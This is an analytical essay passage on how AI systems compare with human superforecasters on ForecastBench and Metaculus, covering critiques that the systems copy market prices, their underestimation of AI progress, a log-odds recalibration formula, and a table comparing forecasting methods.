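An AI system can update its forecasts as often as its operator likes and compound growth without mistakes. By late 2026 such systems roughly matched the best human forecasters on general questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which uses the institute's own continuing test. On Metaculus, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. In early 2026 their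 lead was 1.25 points, which could easily have been due to chance, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results*. In a recent Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and machines, humans came first and second and an AI system from the company Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

General-purpose models were further behind in early 2026. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus' own bots, a standard language model with access to news, ranked 33rd against 1,130 people in the spring Cup. It also ranked 33rd, below the middle, against the 54 people who had answered more than three quarters of the questions.

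Critics question how much of the AI systems' success on ForecastBench is their own, because some of its questions come with a current market price. *The copier line* found that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than the market price they were given, and that none demonstrably beat it. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that some of the market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are easy to answer from databases. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the result, but the objection matters for growing quantities. A system that mostly repeats a market price will forecast too low whenever that price is too low, and it has no price to copy when nobody trades on the question.

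These contests cover topics such as elections, wars and sport, so their averages do not show how well AI systems forecast a quantity that is doubling. The closest evidence is about AI progress itself, which the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated every year, according to Alexander (2026) in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. AI produced an apparent solution to one in September, and in November Levent Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with one of Anthropic's models. One event happening after a 5% forecast is weak evidence, and some experts doubt that AI questions pose a special problem. If the pattern is real, poor arithmetic cannot be the main cause, because AI systems can calculate. They probably learned their expectations about normal rates of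 progress from the people whose writing they were trained on.

A common way to improve AI forecasts could make this worse. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on one such system, finds that language models hedge, giving probabilities too close to 50%. Its remedy is a recalibration that stretches the log-odds:

new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b

With a = 1.5 and b = 0, a forecast of 80% becomes 89%, which helps if the model's forecasts were too close to 50%. A forecast of 9.7%, the superforecasters' average for four AI milestones that all occurred, becomes 3.4%. A positive b would raise every probability, and an operator could estimate b from past questions about AI. But there are few such questions, and many depend on the same underlying progress, so the estimate would be unreliable.

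AI systems may eventually help most with forecasts that depend on a policy, such as the number of cases if a government closes schools. McAndrew and Reich's expert panel had much smaller errors when the assumed policy matched what a state actually did. An AI system can easily work through many combinations of assumptions. But Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year ago, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute is preparing a new test.

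### The methods compared

| Method | Test | Effect | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rules instead of individual judgement | 38 questions from the 2022 tournament | Individuals did not beat no change or trend extrapolation | Good for slow quantities, weak for growing ones |
| Median of many forecasts | The same 38 questions | About one standard deviation more accurate, but shared errors remain | Good |
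| Forecasting the reproduction number | 13 weeks in the United Kingdom, with some people using both methods | Cases slightly better on the log scale and worse on the natural scale; deaths much worse | Weak, because of small numbers and a poor model of deaths |
| Averaging human and model forecasts | Six American COVID-19 surveys | Better for cases, not for deaths | Weak, and mostly from a period of decline |
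| Human forecasts as data for a model | One influenza season, same model with and without them | Better beyond four weeks, worse for the last weeks of growth | Moderate, but it mainly corrected forecasts that were too high |
| Wider or more flexible distributions, different starting values | No direct comparison | Unknown; wider distributions would improve intervals, not medians | Weak |
| Listing sources of improvement | Two benchmark questions, one forecaster | Both results well within the expected range | Weak |
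| Thinking in log or log-odds terms | One forecaster's review of his own record | Later forecasts more accurate | Weak |
| Frequent updating | Epidemic surveys and AI tournaments, without comparison groups | Smaller errors, largely because the horizon is shorter | Good for shorter horizons, weak for correcting the growth rate |
| AI forecasters | ForecastBench and Metaculus contests | About equal to the best humans on general questions, but too low on AI progress | Good for general questions, very weak for growing quantities |
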